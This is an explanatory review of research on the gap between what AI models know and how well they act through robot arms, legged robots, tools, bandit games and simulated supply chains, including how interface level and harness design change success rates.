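# Gaps between what an AI model knows about the world and how well it controls a new body, tool or action space

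## Knowing about the world and acting on it through an interface

Large language models have learned a great deal about objects and everyday tasks from text, and vision-language models have learned from images as well. This *world knowledge* is whatever a model can state, predict or recognise about objects, physics, tasks and dangers, whether or not it can act on it. Since about 2022, researchers have connected these models to robots, simulators and software tools. A model that describes a task correctly may still fail to do it through unfamiliar controls, and how badly it fails depends on both the controls and the model.

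The steps for putting a plate on a stove are easy to describe: find the plate, bring the open gripper to its rim, close the gripper, lift, carry, lower, let go. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study that Anthropic published in July 2026, tested language models on this task and others like it in a simulated kitchen, with a robot arm on a fixed base. At each turn the model received images of the scene and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but not the plate's coordinates, and had to reply with seven numbers describing the gripper's next movement. The newer models often brought the gripper to the right object and sometimes grasped it, but very few attempts went further. Success rates on whole tasks ranged from 0% to 5.5%, and the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed about 11 of 200 attempts.

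Those figures are for models from early and mid-2026. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is much better at specifying gripper positions directly. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Astra was briefly the top-rated model on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built specially for robots. Astra also pauses for seconds at a time between movements. The plate example therefore illustrates a kind of failure but is little evidence of where the limit now lies.

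### The parts of the connection

The model's *observation* is what it receives at each turn, which in the kitchen is the images and the force readings. The *action space* is the set of commands the robot's software will accept. The kitchen arm accepts groups of seven numbers, while other systems accept joint torques, key presses or function calls. The seven numbers describe the motion of the *end-effector*, which is the hand, gripper or tool at the end of a robot arm. They don't specify what each joint should do. A program called a *controller* works that out by taking a target and computing the motor signals needed to reach or hold it, usually many times a second.

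A *policy* is any rule, written or learned, that maps observations to actions. It can be a short Python function or a neural network with billions of parameters. When a language model's replies go straight to the arm, the language model is the policy. In practice, the term overlaps with "controller", which Berman and colleagues use for the Python programs that their models wrote, although those programs map observations to actions. An *embodiment* is a particular robot body with its joints, sensors, gripper and control system. The study used several, including the arm, a four-legged robot with 12 driven joints and a humanoid with 29.

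The plate task runs in *closed loop*, meaning that the model sees the result of each movement before it chooses the next. In *open loop*, the model commits to a whole sequence without seeing any results. One of the study's walking tests was open loop. The model received a map of an L-shaped hallway but no camera images, and had to write every command before the robot took a step. Models generally struggled on the first try and improved after a few practice runs. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 completed any trials, even with twenty practice runs.

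The *interface* connects the model to what it controls. It consists of the observations the model receives, the actions it may send, and the timing of both. Timing matters enough that, in the legged-robot tests, the researchers paused the simulator while the model composed each reply. Otherwise the tests would have shown only that every model reacted too slowly. The *harness* is the software around the model that feeds it observations, stores its memory, offers it tools and carries out its actions. Small details of a harness can change a score. When Berman and colleagues deleted the opening turn from a model's history, the model stopped following the basic conventions of the task and got stuck in loops. They also had to avoid one cloud provider because it silently capped requests at 50 images.

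### Three explanations for one failure

For a fixed task, let S(M, I, H) be the share of attempts that succeed with model M, interface I and harness H. The 5.5% above is the value of S for Mythos Preview with seven-number arm commands in one laboratory's harness. A model's success rate at putting plates on stoves is defined only for a given I and H. If only the interface changes, from I₁ to I₂, the difference S(M, I₂, H) − S(M, I₁, H) is the *interface gap*.

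A low S has at least three possible explanations:

- The knowledge is missing. The model may lack a general fact, such as how to grip a plate, or a particular one, such as where this plate is.
- The knowledge is present but the model does not use it. Asked, it would name the rim; acting, it sends the gripper to the middle of the plate.
- The model uses the knowledge, and that is not enough for execution. It aims for the rim, and the fingers close a centimetre too high.

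For a task with a single decision, the chance of success can be written as S = k · u · e, where k is the chance that the model has the knowledge it needs, u is the chance that it then picks the action this knowledge favours, and e is the chance that the action succeeds. All three depend on the interface and the harness. The product is only a rough guide to diagnosis, because it leaves out lucky successes and a closed loop lets a model repair some of its mistakes. A model can be fairly good at all three parts and still score near zero on a long task. If k, u and e are each 0.9, a single step succeeds 73% of the time, but ten such steps in a row, with no repairs, succeed only about 4% of the time.

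The easiest test is to show the model the same image it sees when acting and ask which object to take, what to do next and where to grip. Wrong answers point to missing knowledge. If the model answers correctly but acts incorrectly in the same situation, it has the knowledge but isn't using it. The difference between the rates of correct answers and correct actions is the *knowing-doing gap*. But a correct verbal answer can leave out information needed to control the hand, as "grip the rim" does by not giving the distance to the rim.

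A further test is therefore to give the model the true state of the scene. Berman and colleagues came close to this with a cursor, a small red X that the model could move over the gripper camera's image to learn what object lay at that point and how far away it was. On a ten-task subset, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32%. In the walking tasks, a compass reading of the robot's heading in degrees helped every configuration they tried. Much of the trouble, then, was missing facts about the scene. Depth maps and colour-coded outlines of the objects made little difference in the kitchen, though they carry much the same information, so the form of the information seems to matter too. The cursor test doesn't show why about two thirds of the attempts still failed, because the cursor gives information about only one point at a time, and only when the model uses it. A cleaner test would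 give the model the exact positions of the plate, stove and gripper at every turn.

One way to test whether execution is the weak link is to let another system handle the movement. The same study paired each language model with MolmoAct, a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motions. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model accepted, edited or replaced it. Every language model succeeded far more often than it had under direct control, but some or all of the gain could be MolmoAct's own skill, because MolmoAct scored higher still with no language model supervising it. The test therefore means little without the VLA's score when it works alone. Three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete by itself provide better evidence. Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of them with MolmoAct's help, so the language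 model must have contributed something.

One of the study's accidents shows how easily a failure can be misdiagnosed. Claude Opus 4.6 was steering a real four-legged robot through an office, with a crosshair drawn on the robot's camera image. It recognised a small trash can ahead, reasoned that the can was out of the way because it was left of the crosshair, and walked the robot into it. The robot caught a leg on the can and dragged it for a couple of metres. The error was Opus 4.6's belief about where the can stood relative to the robot. It had identified the can correctly, its action followed from its belief, and the robot walked as commanded. A quiz on whether robots should avoid trash cans would not have detected this error.

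### Knowing how and knowing that

Philosophers have long argued about a similar gap in people. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacked the "intellectualist legend", the view that knowing how to do something amounts to knowing truths about it. His best-known argument is a regress. A person can apply a truth to a situation cleverly or stupidly, and if applying it cleverly always required consulting another truth first, nobody could ever begin. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposite view in 2001. They held that knowing how to swim is knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for oneself to swim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes an objection to this view. A beginner can watch a swimmer, hear from an instructor "that is a way in which you could swim too", believe it correctly, and still drown. Stanley and Williamson therefore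 add that one must grasp the truth under a "practical mode of presentation", rather than merely observe it. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this does not solve the problem.

Ryle's position implies that the kitchen model does not know how to put the plate on the stove with this arm, however well it recites the steps. On Stanley and Williamson's account, the model may know how *one* could move the plate, but it does not know, in the practical way, that any particular series of seven-number commands is a way for *it* to do so. The closest human case is Pat, an imaginary ski instructor who has taught stunts for twenty years but has never been able to do them. In a survey of 190 people, 81% judged that Pat knows how to do the stunts but cannot do them. Barker (2024) replies in *Knowing How and Being Able* that Pat knows how one could perform them, not how he himself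 could, and that both camps should accept that know-how in the disputed sense requires ability. If Barker is right, the two sides agree that the kitchen model lacks know-how and differ over whether the missing part is more knowledge. The most useful idea for robots comes from Carlotta Pavese, who compares practical grasp to a computer program that breaks a task down into operations the system can already execute. Know-how then depends on which operations are available. The same model could know how to move the plate if "pick up the plate" is one of its commands, but not if it can only send seven-number commands.

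### Two origins: SayCan and RT-2

Early attempts to control robots with language models revealed this dependence. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* describes a model that told a robot to set a microwave timer for five minutes, even though the robot couldn't hear the timer ring and its own processor could have kept the time.

SayCan, a Google system from 2022 and now history, dealt with the problem by giving the model a menu. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, began with a request for help with a spilled drink. A language model might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is reasonable advice and no use to a robot that has none. Their robot already had a stock of short skills, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the apple", each with a text label and a learned estimate of its chance of success from the current state.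 At every step SayCan picked the skill with the highest value of

p(the skill is a useful next step, given the request) × p(the skill succeeds, given the current state).

The system multiplied the language model's score for each skill's label by the learned estimate of that skill's success. The robot carried out the skill with the highest result, the system added that skill to the text, and the scoring repeated until "done" ranked highest. For the spill, the resulting plan was to find a sponge, pick it up and bring it over. Without the success estimates, the share of requests with a valid plan fell from 84% to 67%. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, on requests that tested whether the plan fitted the current state of the robot and the room.

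Ahn and colleagues scored plans and executions separately, which makes it unusually easy to estimate k · u and e from their results. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, 84% of 101 requests led to a valid plan and 74% to a completed task. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. The system planned almost as well in the real kitchen but executed its plans less reliably. When the team added skills for opening and closing drawers, all 21 requests led to a valid plan and the robot completed a third of them, so k · u was 1 and e was 0.33. However, a plan score cannot separate k from u, because an invalid plan may mean that the model lacked the knowledge or that it failed to apply it.

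SayCan's language model chose from a menu of skills and left the movement to other software. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), also from Google, removed the menu. It trained existing vision-language models to take a camera image and an instruction and output eight integers: one to signal the end of the task, three for the gripper's change of position, three for its rotation and one for how far it should open. After each movement, the model received a new image and output the next action. RT-2 was the first system called a vision-language-action model (VLA). In tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, it succeeded about twice as often as the next-best systems. A version that wrote a short plan before each action could pick out a rock as an improvised hammer.

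Brohan and colleagues report that pretraining on the web gave the robot new ways to use the motions covered by its training demonstrations but no new motions, which they attribute to the limited variety of skills in the robot data. Web knowledge helped the robot choose what to pick up and where to put it, while learning how to move still required demonstrations. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, also ran too slowly for fine work, at one to three commands a second.

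## When a model names the right action and takes another

When a robot such as RT-2 fails, the cause may be its arm. Many other tasks involve no physical movement. The model presses a button by writing the button's name, or orders stock by writing a number, and ordinary software carries out the action. In the previous section's notation, e is close to 1 for these tasks, so a failure must come from knowledge that the model lacks (a low k) or does not use (a low u).

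### Buttons with unknown rewards

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested language models on *multi-armed bandits*, games in which a player chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards are unknown. The prompt described a room with coloured buttons and listed every press so far with its reward. The model had to give brief reasoning and its next choice of button. Each game lasted 50 presses. The player has to use some presses to find out which button is best, and those presses may earn low rewards.

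The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule deals with this by giving each button a bonus for uncertainty. In its best-known form, the value of button a is

UCB(a) = m(a) + √(2 ln t / n(a)),

where m(a) is the button's average reward so far, n(a) is the number of times the player has pressed it, and t is the total number of presses. The rule is to press the button with the highest value. The sample prompt in the paper has five buttons and five past presses, which give these values:

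| Button | Rewards so far | Average | Bonus | UCB value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.79 | 2.29 |
| Blue | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.79 | 1.89 |
| Green | 0.3, 0.24 | 0.27 | 1.27 | 1.54 |
| Orange | −0.5 | −0.50 | 1.79 | 1.29 |
| Yellow | none | – | unlimited | unlimited |

The rule picks yellow because nobody has tried it. A *greedy* player, as the study defines the term, picks the best button already tried, which is red.

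To compare knowing with doing, the researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from 2024, to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. They counted the reasoning as correct if the model's own figures gave the right button the highest value. It was correct 87% of the time, so k was 0.87. When its reasoning was correct, the model still chose the greedy button 58% of the time and the right one only 21%, so u was about 0.2. These figures come from the paper's results; its introduction gives 64% for greedy choices.

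Once a player has tried every button, the greedy choice and the UCB choice are the same by definition. So in most of the failures, the model worked out that it should press a new button and then pressed one it had already tried. In ordinary games, the 27B model tried about 65% of the buttons when there were ten and about 45% when there were twenty. When the researchers had it try every button once at the start, it played almost as well as UCB.

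They also trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. Each model wrote its own reasoning and chose a button, and training reinforced the reasoning and choices that led to higher rewards. Afterwards, both models earned rewards closer to what they would have earned by always pressing the best button. The share of buttons the 2B model tried rose by about 12 percentage points, and a bonus for pressing new ones raised it further, from 50% to 70%. The model still explored less well than UCB. Because the 87% figure comes from the 27B model, which they did not train, these results are only indirect evidence that training narrows the knowing-doing gap.

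Greedy play doesn't always reduce reward. With twenty buttons and only 50 presses, the larger Gemma models lost less reward than UCB, which uses many of its presses to explore. Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Greedy Wins* that models trained to imitate UCB outperformed it by exploring less. The 27B model's failure was not following a rule it had been told to follow and had applied correctly in writing.

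The mismatch may also arise before the button press. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) used a poker simulator to examine separately whether agents' stated conclusions followed from their reasoning and whether their actions followed from those conclusions. The agents acted on the conclusions they stated, but those conclusions did not reliably follow from their reasoning. The Gemma model may likewise have calculated the values correctly, but concluded in words that red looked best and then pressed red.

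### Deciding whether to use a tool

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked whether small open models know when they need a calculator or a search engine. They looked for knowledge that a model does not write down, whereas the Gemma model had written out its conclusions.

Whether a question requires a tool depends on the model, since one model may always get a sum right that another gets wrong. The researchers therefore had each model answer every question ten times without tools. If it failed even once, they counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question. Then they offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it. On 4,000 arithmetic problems, the four models made the wrong choice 26.5% to 54.0% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions, the range was 30.8% to 41.8%. Qwen3-8B's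 arithmetic errors were fairly harmless, since most were unneeded calculator calls that took extra time but didn't reduce accuracy. More seriously, Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator but did not call it on 39% of the arithmetic problems.

The researchers used *linear probes* to test what information the models represented internally. As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe predicts "yes" if w · h + b is above zero, where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The researchers trained one probe to predict whether a tool was necessary, with weights w_c, and another to predict whether the model would call it, with weights w_a. Both worked reasonably well on arithmetic. Necessity was harder to predict on TruthfulQA, where little in a question's wording shows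 how hard it is.

Each list of weights is a direction in the space of hidden states. In some middle layers of the Qwen models, the two directions partly lined up. In the late layers, at the last token of the prompt, they were nearly *orthogonal*, or at right angles. The model settles the first token of its reply there, and so whether it will call the tool. If w_c · w_a = 0, moving the hidden state along w_c raises the estimate that a tool is necessary but doesn't change the estimate that the model will call it. The hidden state can therefore carry a strong signal that a tool is needed without making a call any more likely.

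Cheng and colleagues then traced individual questions in two of the models. In most mismatches, the necessity probe was right and the model did the opposite, often when the probe gave a confident prediction. Using the probe's prediction to force or block the tool call cut Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate on unseen arithmetic problems from 41.6% to 9.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 37.8% to 14.8%.

### What a linear probe can show

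A successful probe shows that a simple formula can recover the answer from the hidden state, but not that the model has drawn the same conclusion or that the information affects what the model does. Cheng and colleagues trained their necessity probe on the correct labels, so it was likely to match those labels better than the models' own tool calls did. On arithmetic, it may be detecting little more than the length of the sum. The right angle between the two probes' directions is also weaker evidence than it looks. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal too, and two probes trained on labels that often disagree will tend to point in different directions.

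Researchers can test whether a model uses a signal by changing the signal and seeing whether the action changes. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a small text maze with a key and a locked door. A probe reading the hidden states near the end of the model's reasoning could predict how settled its choice of move was. But when the researchers pushed those states in a direction associated with a particular move, the model switched to that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than after a random push. The model switched far more often when the researchers added a sentence saying that its second choice was correct. It did so in every case where it had been less than 70% sure, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% sure. The pushes may have missed the part of the hidden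 state that the model relies on, so they do not prove that the signal is unused.

Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the gap is visible without a probe. In each, the model correctly said that a direction was blocked when asked separately, but chose that direction when acting and hit the wall. Across all 3,194 decisions, reasoning before acting made the model's moves more consistent with the position that the probes decoded, even though the probes located the model less accurately after it had reasoned. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped in some way other than by improving the model's representation of the maze.

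In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), models played repeated two-choice games against an opponent with fixed habits. A probe estimated those habits from the model's hidden state, and the researchers calculated that the best reply to this estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. This comparison holds whether or not the model uses the information that the probe finds. However, the opponent's habits are nearly the same as the frequencies of its past moves, and a probe trained directly on the move history did about as well, so the hidden-state probe may have computed part of the estimate itself. The researchers still found the same pattern when they used the beliefs that the models stated in words.

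### Seeing the problem and ordering the wrong amount

These experiments used small or older models. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested four large commercial models in July 2026 on a simulated electronics importer. Over 26 simulated weeks, the model decides how much stock to order while six hidden conditions change, including demand, port congestion and the state of a shipping canal. It receives only symptoms, such as longer waits for ships to unload, and must write down its assessment of the situation before each order. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and takes one, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

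A bad result could mean that the model misread the symptoms or that it responded badly to a correct reading. To tell these apart, Deb and Krishnan wrote a reference program that receives exactly the same observations. It keeps a running probability for each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the cheapest action. They also ran a simple rule that ignores the symptoms and always tops up stock to a fixed level. A model's skill is

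skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of model) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference program),

so 0 means no better than ignoring the symptoms and 1 means as good as the reference program. In one episode the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives 562 / 2,169, or 0.26.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
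| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

The models were about equally good at naming problems, usually within a week, but two of them did worse overall than the rule that ignores every symptom. In the $8,539 episode, Sonnet 5 noticed the port congestion in week 16 and immediately skipped its sea order. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it still ordered nothing because it counted 104 units in transit that were stuck behind the same congestion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week canal closure by locking in freight rates for four weeks, paying for air freight and ordering 80 units when customers were buying about 20 a week and 117 were already on the way.

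In both cases the model named the right problem, which is less than naming the right action, so missing knowledge may still explain some of the shortfall. The reference program has the simulation's exact probabilities, while the models have only a description in words, so a model can know that the port is congested without knowing how long the congestion is likely to last. The naming score also counts correct diagnoses without penalising false alarms. Deb and Krishnan report that on seeds with long disruptions, 34% to 43% of correctly diagnosed weeks still ended with empty shelves. This figure is a poor measure of failure to act, because for every model, shelves were empty more often in diagnosed weeks than in undiagnosed ones. The probable reason is that severe problems are easier to notice.

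*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports a smaller gap for models of the same period on cancer treatment decisions. The models had the relevant knowledge but failed to commit to a decision in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, typically listing an acceptable treatment and then asking for more information. Such hesitation can be the right choice in medicine. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, but only because it committed more readily, often to the wrong treatment.

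### Predicting what other people will do

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe and want *theory of mind*. *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 could track the beliefs of characters in a story but struggled to choose actions based on them. *Bridging the Gap between Theory of Mind and Action in LLMs* (2026) introduced the Theory of Mind-to-Action benchmark, which tests whether a model that has correctly inferred someone's state of mind then picks an action that fits, in both cooperative and competitive situations. The paper reports that good reasoning does not guarantee a fitting action, and it proposes making the model analyse the other person's state of mind explicitly before it decides.

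The gap can be large on a related test, SimpleToM. Suppose someone buys a sealed packet whose contents have gone bad. The model must say whether the buyer knows this and, in a separate question, what the buyer will do next. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, answered 99.4% of the questions about states of mind correctly but only 28.9% of those about behaviour. Guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%, so the model was not guessing. It seems to have predicted that people would act on facts that only the reader knows. Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised its behaviour score to 63.2%.

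Zhou and colleagues' explanation, which may apply beyond stories, is that a direct question identifies the belief that matters, but a model that has to act must first work out which one does. Newer models may do this much better. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies, reports that GPT-5 outperformed a human group on tasks in which players had to use their actions to change what others believed.

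### Is a correct statement knowledge?

A sceptic can object that these models never had the knowledge. Their training text includes many explanations of UCB and many stories about mistaken beliefs, so a correct statement may be recitation. If so, the problem is a low k that looks like a low u. Theory-of-mind tests provide good evidence for this. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Tomer Ullman altered familiar test stories in 2023, for example by making an opaque bag transparent, and that models that had passed the originals failed. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that GPT-4o passed a simple test but failed a logically equivalent one, and that its predictions of what people would do often did not fit the beliefs it attributed to them.

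Researchers can answer the objection by changing the facts and checking whether the model's statement changes correctly with them. The model in the bandit study passed this test. The rewards were random, so the right button differed from game to game and the model could not have memorised it. It may have recited the formula, but it applied it correctly to new numbers 87% of the time, and it needed no further knowledge to press the button with the highest value. *STOCKTAKE* also generates its episodes from random seeds, and the models named most of the hidden problems soon after those problems began. Recitation explains neither result. It more plausibly explains general statements that a model can make without considering the case at hand, including warnings about risks that an agent then ignores.

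The evidence from the stories about beliefs is mixed. *Understanding Large Language Models* also describes a finding that many of the errors on Ullman's altered stories disappear when the prompt states the physical implications, such as that people can see into a transparent bag. In those cases the models could reason about beliefs but had missed a fact about the scene. The reminder that helped Llama-3.1-8B is harder to interpret because it may have supplied missing knowledge instead of prompting the model to use what it had, so Saxena and colleagues do not treat the improvement as proof that the model already had the knowledge.

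## How the level of control changes what the same model can do

In robot tests, unlike the button-pressing and stock-ordering tests, the outcome also depends on how much of the movement the model has to work out itself. The same model may keep a robot balanced by writing a short program, but let it fall when it has to choose each motor command in turn.

### Balancing a pendulum

A standard exercise in control engineering is to balance a rod on its end. Take a 1 kg weight at the top of a light rod 1 m long, with a motor at the pivot below. Let θ be the rod's angle from upright in radians, ω its angular speed and u the motor's torque in newton-metres. Gravity tips the rod further over with a torque of 9.8 sin θ. For this mass and length, the angular acceleration is equal to the total torque:

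θ″ = 9.8 sin θ + u.

For small angles, sin θ is close to θ, so with the motor off, the acceleration is about 9.8 θ. The rod therefore falls faster the further it leans. Once it is falling, its lean doubles about every 0.22 seconds.

The usual remedy is the rule

u = −kp·θ − kd·ω.

The first term pushes the rod back in proportion to its lean, and the second resists its motion. Putting the rule into the equation gives

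θ″ = −(kp − 9.8)·θ − kd·ω,

which also describes a weight on a spring with friction. The stiffness of the spring is kp − 9.8. If kp is below 9.8, gravity beats the motor and the rod falls. If kp is above 9.8, the rod accelerates back towards upright, but without friction it would swing through and back for ever. To see what the second term does, define

E = ½ω² + ½(kp − 9.8)·θ²,

which is zero only when the rod is upright and still. It follows from the equation of motion that E changes at a rate of −kd·ω². If kd is positive, E falls whenever the rod is moving. The rod cannot come to rest at a lean, because the spring term would set it moving again, so it ends up upright.

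With kp = 25 and kd = 8, the controller is one line of Python: `torque = -25 * angle - 8 * speed`. A model may write this rule easily, since it is in any control textbook, and still choose poor torques step by step. Suppose the rod leans 0.1 radians to the right but is already swinging back at 0.6 radians per second. The rule gives −2.5 + 4.8 = +2.3 newton-metres, a push to the right to keep the rod from overshooting. A model that reasons "it leans right, so push left" pushes the wrong way. It is ignoring speed, as if kd were zero, and because each torque stays on until the next choice, the swings grow. The program avoids this error by doing the sum correctly at every step, which a model in direct control has to do itself.

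A third interface, in which the pendulum's software accepted a target angle, would make the task trivial. A controller containing the rule would do the balancing, and the model would only have to send the number zero. In real robots, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), position control likewise leaves the dynamics to the controller, while torque control makes the policy responsible for stability and for meeting deadlines. Policies that aren't language models can have the same difficulty. In a hopping experiment the survey recounts, policies trained to output torques directly never learned to hop.

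The level of control also affects timing. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) notes that a model that selects a whole skill hands over that skill's feedback loop, while a model that issues individual motion commands adds its own delay to the loop. In tests by Berman and colleagues, models that answered without first reasoning issued about one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The pendulum's lean can grow from a hundredth of a degree to more than 12 degrees in 2.5 seconds.

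### One set of robots, four interfaces

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman and colleagues varied the level of control deliberately. They tested twelve models from five companies on three simple simulated machines and on the arm, quadruped and humanoid described earlier. The simple machines were an inverted pendulum, a one-legged hopper and a game called TwinFlipper. There were four interfaces:

| Interface | What the model supplies | What chooses each movement |
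|---|---|---|
| Direct control | A torque, force or hand movement at every step | The model |
| Programmatic control | A Python function from observations to actions | The model's program |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward function, a network design and a training schedule | A network the model has trained |
| Policy control | High-level instructions, such as a walking speed | Usually a network that other people trained |

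Not every body had every interface. The arm, for instance, had direct control and a VLA that the model could overrule, but no programmatic interface.

Balancing the legged robots in real time would take about 83 commands a second, more than 200 times the rate at which the models replied. The researchers therefore paused the simulator between commands, and did the same for the simple machines. The direct-control results in both sets of tests are estimates of what these models could do if they were much faster. The researchers kept the simulator running for the arm, which is bolted to a base and can't fall over between commands.

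The pendulum and the hopper are also weak tests because they appear so often in textbooks and code that a model may remember a solution. TwinFlipper avoids this problem because the researchers invented it for the study. The player controls two pinball flippers and scores for the time the ball spends above a set height without touching anything. The game ends when the ball drops past the flippers. Slamming the ball upwards earns some points, but bouncing it gently and repeatedly earns many more.

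Most combinations of model and test had 35 trials. Some reruns of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 had 50, and the arm tests had 200 (40 kitchen tasks with five starting arrangements each). With 35 trials, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance. The large differences between interfaces are better supported.

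### Results under each interface

The study's composite score is a normalised average over bodies and tasks, excluding the navigation tests. It ranges from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. The score is not a success rate, and it combines results from different interfaces, even though the same model can do well with some and badly with others.

On the simple machines, newer Claude models improved most at writing controllers and training policies, and less at direct control. Every model did poorly at TwinFlipper when it had to work the flippers directly. Most generations of Claude did about equally well on their first attempts, and the newer models did better by revising their approach after a failure.

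The gap between interfaces is clearest with the quadruped. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview each wrote Python programs that set the motor torques and kept the robot balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to demonstrate stability. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote controllers about as good, but fell far behind when they had to set the motors directly. The simulator waited for their replies, so slow responses cannot explain the difference. Both models also had the relevant knowledge, at least in the form a program needs, since their code worked.

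Even with programs, only a few models ever balanced the robot securely on the first attempt, and the researchers reset the robot between attempts. Under direct control, Opus 4.6 could keep the robot balanced, but it never got the robot to stand up when the randomised starting position put the robot on its back.

No model stood the humanoid up from a collapsed position. For any one model, zero successes in 35 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%, but rates that high are unlikely because every model scored zero. There was some progress on the easier task of keeping the humanoid upright when it started on its feet, where Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.

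A model that trained its own policy wrote the reward function, chose the network and planned the training schedule, instead of choosing torques or writing the control rule itself. It could run up to 32 copies of the simulator in parallel and had 90 minutes for the simple machines or four hours for the legged robots. Nearly all the models did worse this way than when they wrote a controller in Python. A model can see the effect of a bad line of Python within seconds but can waste a long training run on a badly chosen reward.

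TwinFlipper was the exception. Only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent policy for the game, although it played relatively poorly through the other interfaces. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview also trained the best policies for the legged robots. The ranking of these models therefore depends on the interface as well as the task, and testing only direct control would have underrated GPT-5.4.

The best arm result given earlier, 5.5% under direct control, came from 200 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. Partial progress improved more clearly. Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 or Opus 4.1 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but finished more tasks, because Opus 4.6 made more mistakes and corrections along the way.

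Opus 4.6 could not stand the quadruped up by setting its motors, but it scored about 40 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks in which it sent only walking and turning speeds and a pretrained policy handled the movement. Navigating and standing up are different tasks, so this is not strictly an interface gap. The VLA tests described earlier are a better comparison because they used the same tasks as direct control of the arm.

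Giving the models a larger reasoning budget changed most results little and did not make up for a difficult interface. On the pendulum and the hopper, newer models did somewhat worse with the larger budget, and the researchers tentatively attributed this to overengineering. In the tests of low-level leg control, only GPT-5.4 gained significantly from extra reasoning. These results suggest that the models were not merely choosing torques hastily, since more reasoning should then have helped more of them.

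### Taking the ready-made functions away

How hard a program is to write also depends on the functions it may call. These ready-made functions, called *primitives*, range from "pick up the red cube" down to "calculate the joint angles for this hand position". *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by having twelve models, the newest of which was GPT-5.2 from December 2025, write programs for seven simulated tasks: lifting a cube, stacking cubes, restacking them, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms, and handing over an object with two arms. Each task had 100 trials at each level of control.

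With high-level functions, lifting a red cube takes a few lines. The program asks for a way to grasp the "red cube", sends the hand there, closes the gripper and raises it. With low-level functions, the program has to do roughly this:

1. Take a colour image and a depth image from the camera.
2. Have a segmentation program mark the pixels that belong to the red cube, and keep its most confident answer.
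3. Pass those pixels and their depths to a grasp planner, which returns possible hand positions measured from the camera.
4. Choose one and convert it from the camera's coordinates to the room's.
5. Rewrite the hand's rotation as a *quaternion*, a set of four numbers that the next function requires.
6. Solve for the joint angles that put the hand just above the cube, and move there.
7. Do the same for the cube itself, close the gripper, and solve once more to lift.

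None of the added steps is about cubes. A model that leaves out step 4 sends the hand to the wrong place even though it knows how to pick up a cube.

The study has four levels at which a model writes one program and gets no second chance:

| Level | Functions | Positions of objects | Usage examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | Exact, from the simulator | No |
| S2 | High-level | Estimated from camera images | No |
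| S3 | Low-level | Estimated from camera images | Yes |
| S4 | Low-level | Estimated from camera images | No |

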